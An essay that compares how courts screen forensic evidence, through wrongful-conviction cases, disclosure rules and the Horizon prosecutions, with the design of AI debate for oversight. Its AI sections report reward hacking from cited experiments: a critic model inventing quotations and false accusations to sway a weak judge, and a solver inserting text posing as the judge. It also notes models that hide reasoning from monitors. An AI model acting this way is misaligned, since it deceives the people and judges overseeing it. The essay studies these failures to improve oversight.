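Trial judges have often treated a disagreement about forensic evidence as a reason to let the jury hear it. In Glen Woodall's 1987 trial in West Virginia, the judge left such a dispute to the jury. The jurors had no better means of settling a scientific dispute than the judge had, though leaving it to them may have looked neutral. They convicted Woodall of kidnapping and sexually assaulting two women. One of the prosecution's analysts was Fred Zain, whose work the state's highest court later found unreliable in many cases. DNA testing cleared Woodall in 1992.

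Bite-mark evidence shows how one lenient ruling can support the next. In *People v. Marx* (1975), a California appeals court approved testimony matching a defendant's teeth to a wound, partly because jurors could look at the photographs and casts. Courts elsewhere followed, and over the next decades each decision to admit bite marks gave later courts another precedent, without anyone having to measure how often dentists were right. Arizona juries convicted Ray Krone, an innocent man, after hearing bite-mark evidence at his trial in 1992 and again at his retrial in 1996.

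*Daubert* seems to have made more difference to companies than to criminal defendants. In 2000 the law professor D. Michael Risinger compared reported decisions and found that civil defendants who challenged a plaintiff's expert won most of the time, while criminal defendants who challenged a prosecution expert nearly always lost. The government won all but six of 67 federal appeals over prosecution experts. Defendants who appealed the exclusion of their own experts lost 44 times out of 54.

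Appeals are a skewed sample, because a defendant who persuades a trial judge to exclude the prosecution's expert has no reason to appeal that ruling. Appeal courts also defer heavily to trial judges on these questions, but they do so in civil cases too, so deference alone can't explain the gap between civil and criminal cases. Money probably explains some of the gap, because a company facing a large claim can hire experts to challenge the other side's science.

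Scientists later gave trial judges stronger grounds for excluding forensic evidence. In 2009 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences concluded that nobody had rigorously shown that any forensic method other than nuclear DNA analysis could consistently connect a trace to one particular person or source. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology examined whether methods had what it called foundational validity, meaning that tests had shown them to be repeatable and accurate and had measured their error rates. It found just enough research to support fingerprint comparison, but bite-mark comparison fell far short of the standard.

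In *Panel Discussions on Autopsy of a Crime Lab* (Garrett, 2021), the evidence scholar Jennifer Mnookin, who had helped advise the 2016 council, said that some courts ignored the 2009 report. Others acknowledged that it raised concerns, then admitted the evidence and left the jury to evaluate it. Courts have largely deflected the 2016 report in the same way. People at the Justice Department said the council had overlooked many studies, but when the council asked to see them, the department eventually replied that it had none to add.

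Edward Cheng, another evidence scholar on the panel, thought trial judges were being practical rather than narrow-minded. He pointed out that even microscopic hair comparison has some value, because a blond hair rules out a suspect with black hair, and a straight black hair makes a suspect with such hair somewhat more likely to be the source. If the judge excludes the comparison, the trial goes ahead on the remaining evidence, which may be even less reliable.

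Suppose a juror thinks there is a 20% chance that a hair came from the defendant, and a quarter of other people have hair that would look the same (both figures are invented). An accurate account of the comparison should raise the juror's estimate to 50%. If the trial judge excludes the comparison, the estimate stays at 20%. If the analyst says that only one person in 10,000 would match, close to the claim in Jimmy Ray Bromgard's trial, the estimate rises above 99.9%. In this example, exclusion wastes useful evidence, but exaggeration does far more damage. Holding the analyst to the true figure would be better than either, but nobody knows the true figure for hair.

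Cheng observed that trial judges have tended to stop experts from overstating their findings and admit the rest of their testimony. The Supreme Court of Maryland took this approach in *Abruquah v. State* (2023), ruling 4–3 that a firearms examiner should not have told the jury that bullets came from a particular gun. The majority thought the research could support testimony that the marks on the bullets were consistent with that gun, but nothing stronger.

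### Limits on wording

The US Justice Department has restricted its own analysts in a similar way. Since 2018 it has issued standard wording for testimony and reports, one discipline at a time. Its fingerprint analysts may report a "source identification", but may not say that the print came from one person to the exclusion of everyone else. They may not claim that their method has a zero error rate, or cite the number of comparisons they have performed as a measure of their accuracy, as FBI hair examiners had often done. The rules don't bind state and local laboratories, and a juror may not hear much difference between a "source identification" and the claim it replaced.

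Limits on analysts' testimony do not control what lawyers say afterwards. After a 1988 murder in Pennsylvania, police recovered hairs from a stocking mask, and an analyst compared them with Drew Whitley's. The prosecutor's closing argument went further than the analyst's testimony. Whitley spent about 17 years in prison before DNA testing of the hairs cleared him in 2006. Closing arguments come after the witnesses have finished, so the defence can object or give its own interpretation but cannot ask the analyst whether the prosecutor is right. In many American courts the prosecution also speaks last.

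Experiments on mock jurors suggest that milder wording often has little effect even when everyone keeps to it. In *How Jurors Evaluate Fingerprint Evidence*, Brandon Garrett and Gregory Mitchell (2013) varied how an examiner described a match. Participants who heard a simple statement and those who heard a detailed claim of near certainty hardly differed in their views of the suspect's guilt. Participants gave the evidence less weight when the examiner admitted that a mistake was possible.

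Garrett, Nicholas Scurich and William Crozier (2020) found similar results in *Mock Jurors' Evaluation of Firearm Examiner Testimony*, with about 200 participants for each version of the testimony. They tested phrases that examiners use, phrases that government bodies recommend, and phrases that judges had imposed in real cases. Most of the cautious versions produced as many guilty verdicts as a plain declaration of a match. Only the statement that the examiner "cannot exclude" the defendant's gun reduced guilty verdicts.

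Cheng concluded from Garrett's research that giving jurors actual error rates or statistical results can matter much more than adjusting the expert's language. Trial judges who negotiate over an expert's wording may therefore be focusing on the wrong part of the testimony. But to show that error rates make jurors more sensitive to a method's accuracy, researchers would also have to vary the rate and see whether jurors trusted the accurate methods more than the inaccurate ones.

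### Evidence produced by machines

When an expert witness relies on an AI system, Rule 702 applies to the expert's opinion. Which rule applies is less clear when a party offers the output alone, or through an employee who ran the program but does not know how it works. Furman gives facial recognition as an example. Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying Rule 702's requirements to the output itself.

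The committee published a draft for comment in August 2025. The draft covered all "machine-generated evidence" except the output of simple scientific instruments, according to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*. U.S. Courts' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) lists two hearings and more than 70 written comments. According to Furman, most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. A few saw no problem that needed a rule yet. Many, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, replied that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

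In May 2026 the committee rewrote the draft but did not send it forward. The new version covers only artificial intelligence and would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result. A trial judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances, such as convincing validation tests. The party offering the evidence would have to give the other side reasonable notice. Under a draft note, trial judges should consider whether anyone has validated the system in conditions like those of the case, and whether the opponent and independent evaluators have access to it. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the trial judge should usually exclude it, although studies showing a low error rate could make up for the missing explanation.

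None of this is in force. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years away. The committee then scheduled an October symposium to consider whether it needed the rule at all, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee on Evidence*, a submission from Lawyers for Civil Justice. More recently, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

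The committee is concerned in part that lawyers cannot cross-examine an AI process. In AI debate, they or another AI could question the system, but somebody would have to check its answers too.

### Borrowing rules of evidence for AI debate

Courts have long experience with high-stakes arguments before fallible people, and many of their rules exclude relevant evidence that is likely to mislead. They limit the use of a person's character to prove what that person did, second-hand statements by people who are not in court, and past convictions to discredit a witness. Designers of AI debate could adapt such rules by training debaters not to make certain kinds of argument, or by having a mediator remove those arguments before the debate judge sees them. For instance, a mediator might delete a debater's complaint that its opponent lied in an earlier debate, because even a true and relevant complaint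 could distract the judge from the answer under discussion.

A rule's long history in court is only weak evidence that it works. Furman reports that many courts have misapplied the test for using a defendant's past convictions, letting in convictions that resembled the crime charged or were otherwise inflammatory. Appeal courts seldom had the chance to correct these errors. Designers of AI debate, unlike courts, can run the same debates with and without a rule and compare the judge's accuracy.

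A rule about quotations is the easiest to enforce. When only the debaters have read the story, a dishonest one could invent a passage. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had software compare each quotation with the story and show the judge whether the words appeared there. This check does not require deciding which debater is right. It cannot detect a genuine quotation used out of context, so the opponent still has to supply the missing lines.

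In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) saw what can happen without such a check. RLAIF is training in which an AI judge supplies the reward. They trained a single model to solve mathematics problems and, as the critic, to attack the solutions. In one set of runs, they weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The critic then routinely made up quotations or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and it easily swayed the judge. Software could have caught any quotation missing from the solution or the problem, but not every false claim about a misreading.

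When the solver trained without a critic, it learned to insert comments into its answers that were written as if by the judge or the critic. About 30% of the way through training, it was doing this in roughly 90% of cases. A mediator could also have removed these comments without knowing any mathematics.

Designers can also instruct the debate judge to reject outside claims that a debater has not proved, such as a theorem cited only by name or a finding from a study the judge cannot read. Courts restrict second-hand statements for a similar reason, since nobody can question the person who made them. But instructing the judge to reject a claim is weaker than removing it, because the judge has already read it and may be influenced by it. The rule can also hurt an honest debater who cites a real theorem but has no space to prove it.

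Instructing the debaters may achieve even less. Kenton and colleagues prompted some critics to confirm correct solutions and criticise only material flaws, but the reward went up whenever the judge rejected a solution. Early in training, the critic often conceded. By the end it rarely did, and it picked at minor ambiguities as much as a critic told to argue against every solution. A rule that conflicts with the reward therefore must be enforced, either by a penalty in training, as Kenton and colleagues used for their word limits on critics, or by a filter the debater cannot bypass.

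Rules about format can also do harm. When Kenton and colleagues told the solver to write its work in numbered steps of limited length, again without a critic, accuracy peaked lower than in their ordinary training and then fell rapidly. They suspected that following the format had taken effort away from the mathematics.

Another of the committee's drafts, on deepfakes, suggests a way to ration checks of facts that software cannot easily verify. The committee is keeping it in reserve in case courts come to need it. Under the draft, a party who alleges that AI fabricated a recording must first produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. If it does, the other side must show that the recording is more likely than not authentic. In an AI debate, a similar rule would stop a critic from forcing a laborious check with an unsupported accusation, though it would also protect a falsehood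 that the critic suspected but could not yet support with evidence.

### Whether screening defeats the purpose

Screening expert claims for truth seems to require a judge who can reliably tell sound claims from unsound ones, which is the ability that the contest between opposed advocates was meant to replace. If judges had that ability, juries would hardly need the advocates to expose unsound claims. This objection is especially strong against *Daubert*, because few trial judges have any scientific training.

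It applies less where the screening question is easier than the question in dispute. For example, it is easier to find out whether anyone has measured the accuracy of bite-mark comparison than whether a particular mark came from Ray Krone's teeth, and easier to check whether a sentence appears in a story than to work out what the story implies. But judges do not always ask the easier question. They could have asked for accuracy studies of bite marks in the 1970s, yet courts admitted the evidence without them for decades. Precedent and concern about hampering the prosecution do not affect the checks made by quotation-checking software.

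Another weakness of screening in criminal courts is that it usually depends on the defence to object. A lawyer who fails to recognise an error will neither object to it nor cross-examine the analyst about it. In the earlier invented example, the opponent raised 36 errors in 100 and the contest corrected about 25. If a screen first removes 40% of all errors without anyone having to object, the screen and the contest together remove or correct about 55 errors in 100. If a trial judge instead excludes 40% of the errors that the opponent raises, and the rest go to the jury, the total is only about 30.

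A mediator that screens arguments automatically may wrongly delete an honest debater's best one, and the debate judge would then never learn that it existed. It therefore seems safer to let mediators apply narrow, checkable rules than to let them remove anything they classify as misleading. If designers do use a broader filter, they should at least keep the deleted arguments for review.

Cheng also noted that excluding weak methods everywhere might push laboratories to produce better evidence, but that trial judges rule on one case at a time and hesitate to exclude useful evidence. Designers of AI debate, by contrast, can apply a rule to every debate from the start, and debaters in training will adapt to it. For courts, Cheng preferred that trial judges act less as gatekeepers and more as facilitators. They could order full disclosure and give the defence access to forensic databases, laboratory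 procedures and machines so that it could run its own tests.

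## Giving the opponent the underlying data

A well-informed question could have exposed the error in Gary Dotson's trial. In other trials, the sign of an error was in a laboratory notebook or an undisclosed report, and questions based on the testimony alone were unlikely to reveal it. Garrett and Neufeld identified thirteen exonerees' cases in which the state had failed to disclose helpful forensic evidence or had fabricated results. The evidence surfaced only after DNA testing, later investigations or civil suits. The true number may be higher, because trial transcripts don't contain what one side withheld.

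### Results that stayed in the file

In 1982 a Virginia laboratory examined stains on a blanket from the bed of a woman who had been raped and fatally stabbed. The examiner found an uncommon blood protein, and told police that about 10% of black people had it but that she knew of no white person who did. The victim was white and had said before she died that her attacker was black, so the protein probably came from him. Earl Washington, who became a suspect the following year, did not have it. The laboratory then issued an amended report that called the protein result inconclusive, although nobody had done further testing. The defence received only the amended report, and Washington, who was innocent, was sentenced to death.

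A lawyer who asks the right question may still not expose an error without a document to check the answer against. At Gene Bibbins's 1987 trial in Louisiana, a fingerprint examiner testified that prints from the crime scene were unusable. When asked whether she had checked this with the state crime laboratory and whether it had reached the same result, she said yes to both. But the laboratory had excluded Bibbins as the source of the prints in a written report that the defence did not have.

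### The Josiah Sutton case

In 1999 a Texas jury convicted Josiah Sutton of a rape that two men had committed in the back seat of the victim's car. Christy Kim, an analyst at the Houston police laboratory, had tested semen from a vaginal swab and from a stain on the seat. Her raw data and bench notes (the records an analyst makes during a test) indicated that the swab contained DNA from the woman and two men. The seat stain appeared to come from one man, who could not have been Sutton.

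Neither the laboratory's official report nor Kim's testimony mentioned that exclusion. The report described the seat stain as a mixture that could have come from Sutton, the woman and another man.

William Thompson, a specialist in forensic evidence who reviewed the case in 2003, showed that the two samples together pointed even more strongly to Sutton's innocence. The woman had not had sex recently, so the semen on the seat almost certainly came from one of the rapists. His DNA profile also fitted one of the two men whose DNA was in the swab. Subtracting it from the mixture left the second rapist's profile, which did not fit Sutton either.

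Michael Bromwich, who led an independent investigation of the laboratory, agreed in 2007 that Kim had failed to report an exclusion, but thought her poor testing left part of the evidence inconclusive. Either way, the defence needed her working records to see the problem.

The laboratory's report also gave the wrong statistic. It stated that 1 in 694,000 black people would have Sutton's DNA profile, which would matter if the sample had come from one person whose profile matched his. Because the sample was a mixture, the useful figure was the share of people who could have contributed to it. Thompson put that at 1 in 15, or 1 in 8 among black men in Texas.

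The gap is large because a mixture is compatible with many profiles. At each place in the genome that a laboratory tests, a person has two variants, one from each parent. Suppose a mixture shows four variants at one place, and each accounts for 20% of the variants in the population. If the suspect has the first and second, then 2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 8% of people share his combination. But anyone whose two variants are both among the four could have contributed, which includes 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of people. Over five such places, these probabilities multiply to about 1 in 305,000 for sharing the suspect's combinations and about 1 in 9 for being a possible contributor.

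| | At one place | At five places |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People with the suspect's exact profile | 8% | about 1 in 305,000 |
| People who could have contributed to the mixture | 64% | about 1 in 9 |

In a city with 100,000 black men, a frequency of 1 in 8 means about 12,500 possible contributors, while 1 in 694,000 suggests that Sutton is probably the only one.

Kim gave the jury no figure, but she testified that no two people except identical twins have the same DNA, and that she had detected Sutton's pattern in the samples. Jurors could easily have concluded that the DNA was his alone. A defence expert with only the laboratory's report could have noticed the wrong statistic, because the report described a mixture, but would have needed the data behind the report to discover that the seat stain excluded Sutton. A new DNA test cleared him in 2003.

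### Opinions the defence never heard

At Roy Brown's 1992 murder trial in New York, a dentist called by the defence, Homer Campbell, testified that one bite mark on the victim showed six upper teeth, whereas Brown had only four. The prosecution's dentist, Edward Mofson, acknowledged the differences but said they were explainable, and that the marks were similar to Brown's teeth to a reasonable degree of dental certainty.

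The jury therefore heard one dentist on each side. Neither the jury nor the defence knew that Lowell Levine, a dentist who worked with the State Police, had already told the prosecutor that the marks excluded Brown. The jury would have found Campbell's view harder to dismiss if it had known that an expert consulted by the state shared it. Brown spent 15 years in prison before DNA testing implicated another man.

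Ray Krone's defence did not know before his trial that the police had first consulted a dentist who thought Krone's teeth clearly did not fit the marks. If prosecutors can consult several experts and disclose only the one who agrees with them, a weak method becomes even less reliable. If each expert wrongly declares a match 20% of the time, independently of the others, a prosecutor who consults up to three has a 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, chance of getting at least one false match. A jury that hears only about the match will treat it as if it had a 20% error rate.

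### What prosecutors must disclose

The basic American disclosure rule comes from *Brady v. Maryland* (1963). John Brady admitted taking part in a robbery in which a man was killed, but said his companion had done the killing. The prosecution had withheld a statement in which the companion admitted to it. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors violate a defendant's right to due process if they withhold favourable evidence that is material to guilt or punishment, even if they do so in good faith. Under later rulings, evidence is material if there is a reasonable probability that disclosing it would have changed the result. The duty also covers favourable evidence that the police hold and the prosecutor has not seen.

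Under *Brady*, prosecutors must predict before trial what would help the defence. A prosecutor with no scientific training may not realise that a line in an analyst's notes excludes the defendant. If the prosecutor decides the notes are not material, the defence usually does not know there is a decision to challenge.

In Armand Villasana's case, an analyst had not handed over notes showing there was enough material for DNA testing. The notes eventually led the defence to do more testing, and DNA exonerated him. When he sued, a federal appeals court ruled in 2004 that *Brady* did not cover the notes, because it applied only to evidence that a reasonable prosecutor would have recognised as material at the time. Disclosure is supposed to help the defence recognise errors, but this ruling made it depend on whether a reasonable prosecutor would have seen the evidence's significance first.

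Since December 2022, Federal Rule of Criminal Procedure 16 has required prosecutors, if the defendant asks, to provide a complete statement of the opinions their expert will give and the reasons for them. They must also provide a list of the cases in which the expert has testified during the previous four years. Previously, they had to provide only a summary of the expert's testimony. The new rule makes it harder to surprise the defence, but a complete statement may not reveal that the analyst misread the data. For DNA evidence, the American Bar Association recommends disclosing the laboratory's case file and notes as well as its report. This is safer than letting the prosecution choose what to disclose, provided that the defence has time to read the file and someone who understands it.

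Disclosure may also come too late. In *United States v. Ruiz* (2002), the Supreme Court held that, before a defendant pleads guilty, prosecutors need not hand over material that would undermine their witnesses' credibility. Courts disagree about whether prosecutors must disclose evidence of the defendant's innocence at that stage.

### The right to question the analyst who did the test

An opponent may not be able to tell from notes alone why an analyst repeated a test or left out a result. After *Melendez-Diaz* gave defendants the right to confront the analysts who wrote laboratory certificates, prosecutors began to see whether courts would let another analyst testify instead.

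In *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011), a drink-driving case, the analyst who had measured the defendant's blood alcohol was on unpaid leave. The prosecution called a colleague who had neither done the test nor watched it. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that this did not satisfy the defendant's right to confront the witnesses against him. The colleague could not tell the jury why the laboratory had put the analyst on leave, or whether the reason was related to the quality of the analyst's work.

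A year later, *Williams v. Illinois* made the law much less clear. An expert had testified that Sandy Williams's DNA matched a profile that an outside laboratory had produced from a rape victim's swab, but nobody from that laboratory appeared at trial. Five justices allowed the testimony but disagreed about why. Four of them argued that the expert had mentioned the outside laboratory's work only to explain her own opinion, not to prove that work accurate.

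The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Smith v. Arizona* (2024). An analyst had tested suspected drugs and then left the laboratory. A substitute read her notes and report and told the jury his "independent opinion" that the items were drugs. All nine justices agreed that the state court had to reconsider the conviction. The majority reasoned that the substitute's opinion supported the prosecution's case only if the absent analyst's statements were true, so the prosecution was using her statements as evidence. The Court did not decide whether her notes counted as testimony, and the right to confront her applies only if they did.

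Together, these rulings make it harder for a laboratory to send a witness who cannot answer questions about the work. But they do not require the prosecution to give the defence the notes before questioning begins. They also do little when a program produces the result, since American courts have generally held that a machine's raw output is not a statement by a witness.

### Access to forensic software

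Laboratories now use software to interpret DNA mixtures like the one in Sutton's case. The software estimates how much more probable the data would be if the defendant had contributed to the mixture than if he had not. The estimate depends on assumptions about damaged DNA, contamination and the like. Companies that sell the software often treat its source code as a trade secret.

Courts have disagreed about whether the defence may inspect the source code of DNA-analysis software. In 2015 a California appeals court refused to let Martell Chubbs, a murder defendant, see the code of TrueAllele. In 2021 a New Jersey appeals court allowed Corey Pickett's experts to examine the same program's code if they kept it confidential. TrueAllele's developer had objected that the code ran to about 170,000 lines and that testing the program on samples of known origin was a better way to assess its accuracy.

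That objection has some force, because reading code cannot show how often a program is right about real mixtures, and few defence experts could read so much of it. But a validation study covers only the kinds of samples the researchers tried, and it may have tested an earlier version of the program. In 2016 a federal judge ordered New York City's laboratory to disclose the code of a program it had written. Nathaniel Adams, a computer scientist working for the defence, found a function that discarded data in some circumstances. The laboratory's published descriptions of the method did not mention this function.

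Running a second program on the same data can also reveal a problem. In a New York murder case against Oral Hillary, analysts used TrueAllele and its competitor STRmix on the same DNA evidence. TrueAllele gave no useful result, while STRmix's result strongly favoured the prosecution. The trial judge excluded the STRmix result because the local laboratory had not properly validated the program for its own use, and Hillary was acquitted in 2016. The defence knew from the disagreement where to look for a problem, without anyone having to read the code, although the disagreement did not show which program was right.

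### The British Post Office prosecutions

British courts went wrong on a much larger scale by trusting Horizon, an accounting system run by the technology company Fujitsu. The Post Office began installing it in branches in 1999. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office blamed the sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran the branches. More than 900 were convicted in cases that relied on Horizon data, and the Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them.

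Until 2000, anyone who relied on a computer record in an English criminal trial had to prove that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement, which lawyers had found burdensome. Courts then presumed that a computer was working unless there was some evidence that it was not. This presumption is reasonable for a device that both sides can examine, but a sub-postmaster could rarely find evidence of a fault in Horizon because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error records.

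Seema Misra ran a branch in Surrey. Her lawyers hired Charles McLachlan, a computing expert, and repeatedly asked for information about Horizon's faults, but they did not get what they needed. A jury convicted her of theft in 2010, and she went to prison while pregnant.

In 2019 a High Court judge found that Horizon contained bugs that could cause false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, including Misra's, after finding that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or to disclose what it knew. Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024.

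A presumption like this one should apply only after the party relying on the record has handed over the system's fault reports and a list of changes to the system. The rule discussed earlier for AI debate, that a critic must support an accusation before anyone checks it, needs a similar condition. If the critic cannot see the records that would support the accusation, the rule protects whoever controls them.

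### Experiments that hid the text from the judge

The best-known debate experiments of 2023 and 2024 gave both debaters all the evidence and withheld it only from the judge. Michael and colleagues used people for every role, most of them members of a university debating team. The debaters could show the judge short extracts from the story, and software confirmed that the extracts were genuine. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. They also needed to see less of the story in debates, an average of 3.5% compared with 5.8% in consultancies.

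The judges' mistakes in consultancy are especially relevant to disclosure because a judge could question the consultant but had no other source of information, much like a lawyer who must cross-examine an analyst without the laboratory file. In 52% of the roughly 25 mistaken consultancies, the judge failed to extract the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. That percentage is imprecise because there were so few cases, but Khan and colleagues later found the same problem in 74% of mistaken consultancies with AI consultants and human judges. They point out that if no contrary evidence appears, the judge cannot tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it.

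Both groups of researchers used questions about science-fiction stories, so the judges could not rely on what they already knew. The table gives the percentage of correct judgments.

| Experiment | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michael and colleagues: human debaters, human judges | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues: AI debaters, human judges | not tested | 80% | 78% |
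| Khan and colleagues: AI debaters, human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues: AI debaters, AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Michael and colleagues found no benefit from debate when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Full access to the underlying data did not help GPT-4 much because it used the data poorly, quoting far less new evidence than people did. A few months later, Khan and colleagues got better results from AI debaters by generating many versions of each argument and choosing the most persuasive.

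They also varied what AI debaters could show the judge. Judges were less accurate without verified quotations, and most accurate when the debaters could present only quotations, with no arguments. Part of the benefit of debate for these judges evidently came from receiving passages they could trust.

### When the judge can see everything

In the experiment with AI judges, debate raised accuracy from 48% to 76%, while a judge that could read the story scored 92.5%. Debate therefore closed (76 − 48) ÷ (92.5 − 48), or about 63%, of the gap. Giving the judge the story would have closed all of it, but a real body of evidence may be far too long for a person to read. The experiment does not show whether debate helps a judge who has all the evidence but cannot tell what it means.

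Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine sets of questions, with AI systems in every role. In three sets, only the debaters could read a source article. On these, judges generally did better with a debate than when they answered alone without the article, although the weakest judge gained nothing. Every judge did best when it read the article and answered alone.

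Five other question sets, covering subjects that included mathematics, logic and science, had no hidden article. Debate still beat consultancy, but consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant must defend a wrong answer half the time. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate modestly improved the accuracy of one judge, GPT-3.5. For Gemini Pro 1.0 the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and the weakest and strongest judges did worse after a debate. The strongest judge was the same model as the debaters, so they could give it little new information. On the ninth set, which combined text with images that everyone could see, debate made no clear difference.

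Khan and colleagues had found something similar in smaller tests. When GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself on ten standard question sets, debate beat the simpler methods on only one. Debates between copies of GPT-4 also did not improve the accuracy of a weaker judge, Claude 2.

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of hiding information. Mathematics problems differ from questions about stories in many other ways, and Kenton and colleagues did not test a judge who had both the article and a debate about it. Researchers hid the text because, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* explains, doing so is one way to imitate the gap between people and AI systems that know much more. But a future system might also reason in ways that its judge cannot follow, and letting the judge read everything would not solve that problem.

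Later work suggests that debate can help even when nothing is hidden from the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the judge saw both the problem and the proposed solution, which was either a computer program or an answer to a visual puzzle. In three of five model pairings, a critic improved the judge's score, which balanced performance on right and wrong solutions, by 7 to 16 percentage points over consultancy. The critic helped mainly by giving the judge something specific to check, such as an input that made the program fail. It made no difference in the other two pairings, where the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Human judges have also improved when no text was hidden, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

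None of these experiments reproduced the situation in Sutton's trial, where one side had the data and the other had only a misleading summary. Researchers could reproduce it by giving one debater the whole story and the other only the passages the first had quoted. Comparing those debates with ordinary ones would show how much the opponent's access to the story contributes.

### What a model would have to disclose

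An AI system's nearest equivalent to bench notes is the reasoning it writes before it answers. Khan and colleagues gave each debater a private scratchpad that the other participants could not read, and Kenton and colleagues likewise showed the judge only the debaters' arguments. This was sensible for experiments with assigned answers, since a debater might have written in its private reasoning that its own side was wrong. Outside such experiments, a critic would most want that kind of information. If a model writes down an objection in its reasoning and leaves it out of its answer, the omission is similar to what the Houston laboratory did.

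If critics can read a debater's private reasoning and win by quoting its doubts, training will reward debaters for not writing their doubts down. One compromise is to let critics read the reasoning only in separate audits whose results never affect the debater's reward. Even then, the reasoning may be incomplete. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to.

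The model's internal parameters are billions of numbers that are much harder to interpret than DNA software, so access to them is not a simple substitute. A critic may learn more by questioning a copy of the model. The critic could change one detail of the problem to see whether the answer changes as it should, or ask the same question many times to see how often the answer varies. Defence experts can test DNA software similarly if they are allowed to run it on mixtures with known contributors.

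Developers can also record what a system does instead of relying on its own description. The log might include the documents the system opened, the programs it ran and every result it received, and it should include discarded attempts. In the main experiments by Khan and colleagues, each debater generated sixteen versions of an argument, and only the most persuasive reached the opponent and the judge. The experiment was designed that way, but a model that runs a test forty times and reports only the one success leaves its reader in the same position as Roy Brown's jury. If the developer's software automatically sends the critic the full log, nobody has to decide in advance which parts would help the other side.

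## Equipping the opponent to find the error

A laboratory file or a full log helps only an opponent who can understand it. Garrett and Neufeld reviewed 137 trials of people whom DNA testing later cleared and found that the defence had an expert in only 19 of them, or about 14%. That lack of expertise helps explain why so few defence lawyers challenged the invalid testimony.

Even when the defence had an expert, the expert's help was often limited. Echols Hansbarger, who told Gerald Davis's jury that the semen could not have come from Davis, received $100 for his work. In Oklahoma, Curtis McCarty's expert was the chief chemist of a crime laboratory in Kansas City, but he reviewed only the report of the prosecution's analyst, Joyce Gilchrist, and did no tests of his own. He could correct her use of population statistics, but he could not tell from the report that she had altered and fabricated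 laboratory records. An Oklahoma court gave that misconduct as a reason for ordering a new trial in 2005. McCarty spent 22 years in prison before he was exonerated.

In Stephen Linscott's trial, the defence expert rejected the idea that anyone could attach a probability to a hair match. The prosecutor then told the jury that the expert had endorsed the idea. An appeals court reversed the conviction, calling the prosecutor's claim a "calculated, rank misrepresentation".

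The study covers only convictions, so it can't show how often a defense expert helps win an acquittal. Garrett and Neufeld attribute the shortage of these experts largely to a lack of funding. Most states did not routinely pay for forensic experts for defendants who could not afford them, and courts often refused funding even when forensic evidence was central to the case.

### The right to expert help

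In *Ake v. Oklahoma* (1985), the Supreme Court gave some poor defendants a right to expert help. Oklahoma had charged Glen Ake with two murders, and his only defence was insanity. Psychiatrists had examined him to see whether he was fit to stand trial, but none had assessed his state of mind at the time of the killings, and the trial judge refused to pay for a psychiatrist to do so. The Court held that once a defendant shows that his sanity is likely to be a significant issue, the state must give him access to a competent psychiatrist. It weighed the cost to the state against the defendant's interest in an accurate verdict and the risk of error if he had no expert, and the same reasoning could apply to a defendant who needs an expert on fingerprints or blood.

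In *Caldwell v. Mississippi*, decided a few months later, Bobby Caldwell had asked for fingerprint and ballistics experts. The Court declined to decide whether the state might ever have to provide them, because he had offered little more than a general assertion that they would help. Many lower courts have since applied *Ake* to other kinds of expert, but they usually want the defence to explain what the expert would contribute. A lawyer who does not understand the evidence may need an expert to write that explanation.

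A state can also provide an expert too late to be useful. James McWilliams faced a possible death sentence in Alabama in 1986. A neuropsychologist examined him, but his lawyers received the report two days before the sentencing hearing, and the trial judge refused to give them an expert who could help them use it. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *McWilliams v. Dunn* (2017), five of the nine justices found that Alabama had not done enough. According to the American Bar Association's *Supreme Court Reaffirms Duty to Provide Psychiatric Assistance to Capital Defendants* (2017), *Ake* requires an examination as well as help with evaluating the findings, preparing the defence and presenting it. A correct report is not enough on its own, because the lawyer still has to explain the findings to people who know even less.

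### Anthony Ray Hinton's expert

At Anthony Ray Hinton's trial, his expert gave the jury good reason to doubt the state's evidence, but the jury did not believe the expert. In 1985 a robber killed two restaurant managers in Birmingham, Alabama, and a third manager survived a similar attack. The survivor identified Hinton, whose witnesses said he had been at work in a warehouse. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hinton v. Alabama* (2014), bullet comparisons were the only evidence linking him to the two murders. Police had taken a revolver from the house he shared with his mother, and two state examiners testified that all six bullets from the three crimes had come from it.

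The trial judge allowed $1,000 for a defence expert, $500 for each murder charge. He believed this was the legal maximum but invited Hinton's lawyer to apply again if he needed more. Alabama had abolished the limit more than a year before Hinton's arrest, but the lawyer did not know this and never applied for more. After a long search he found one person willing to work for the money, Andrew Payne, whose degree was in civil engineering and whose experience was in military ordnance. The lawyer thought Payne lacked the necessary expertise.

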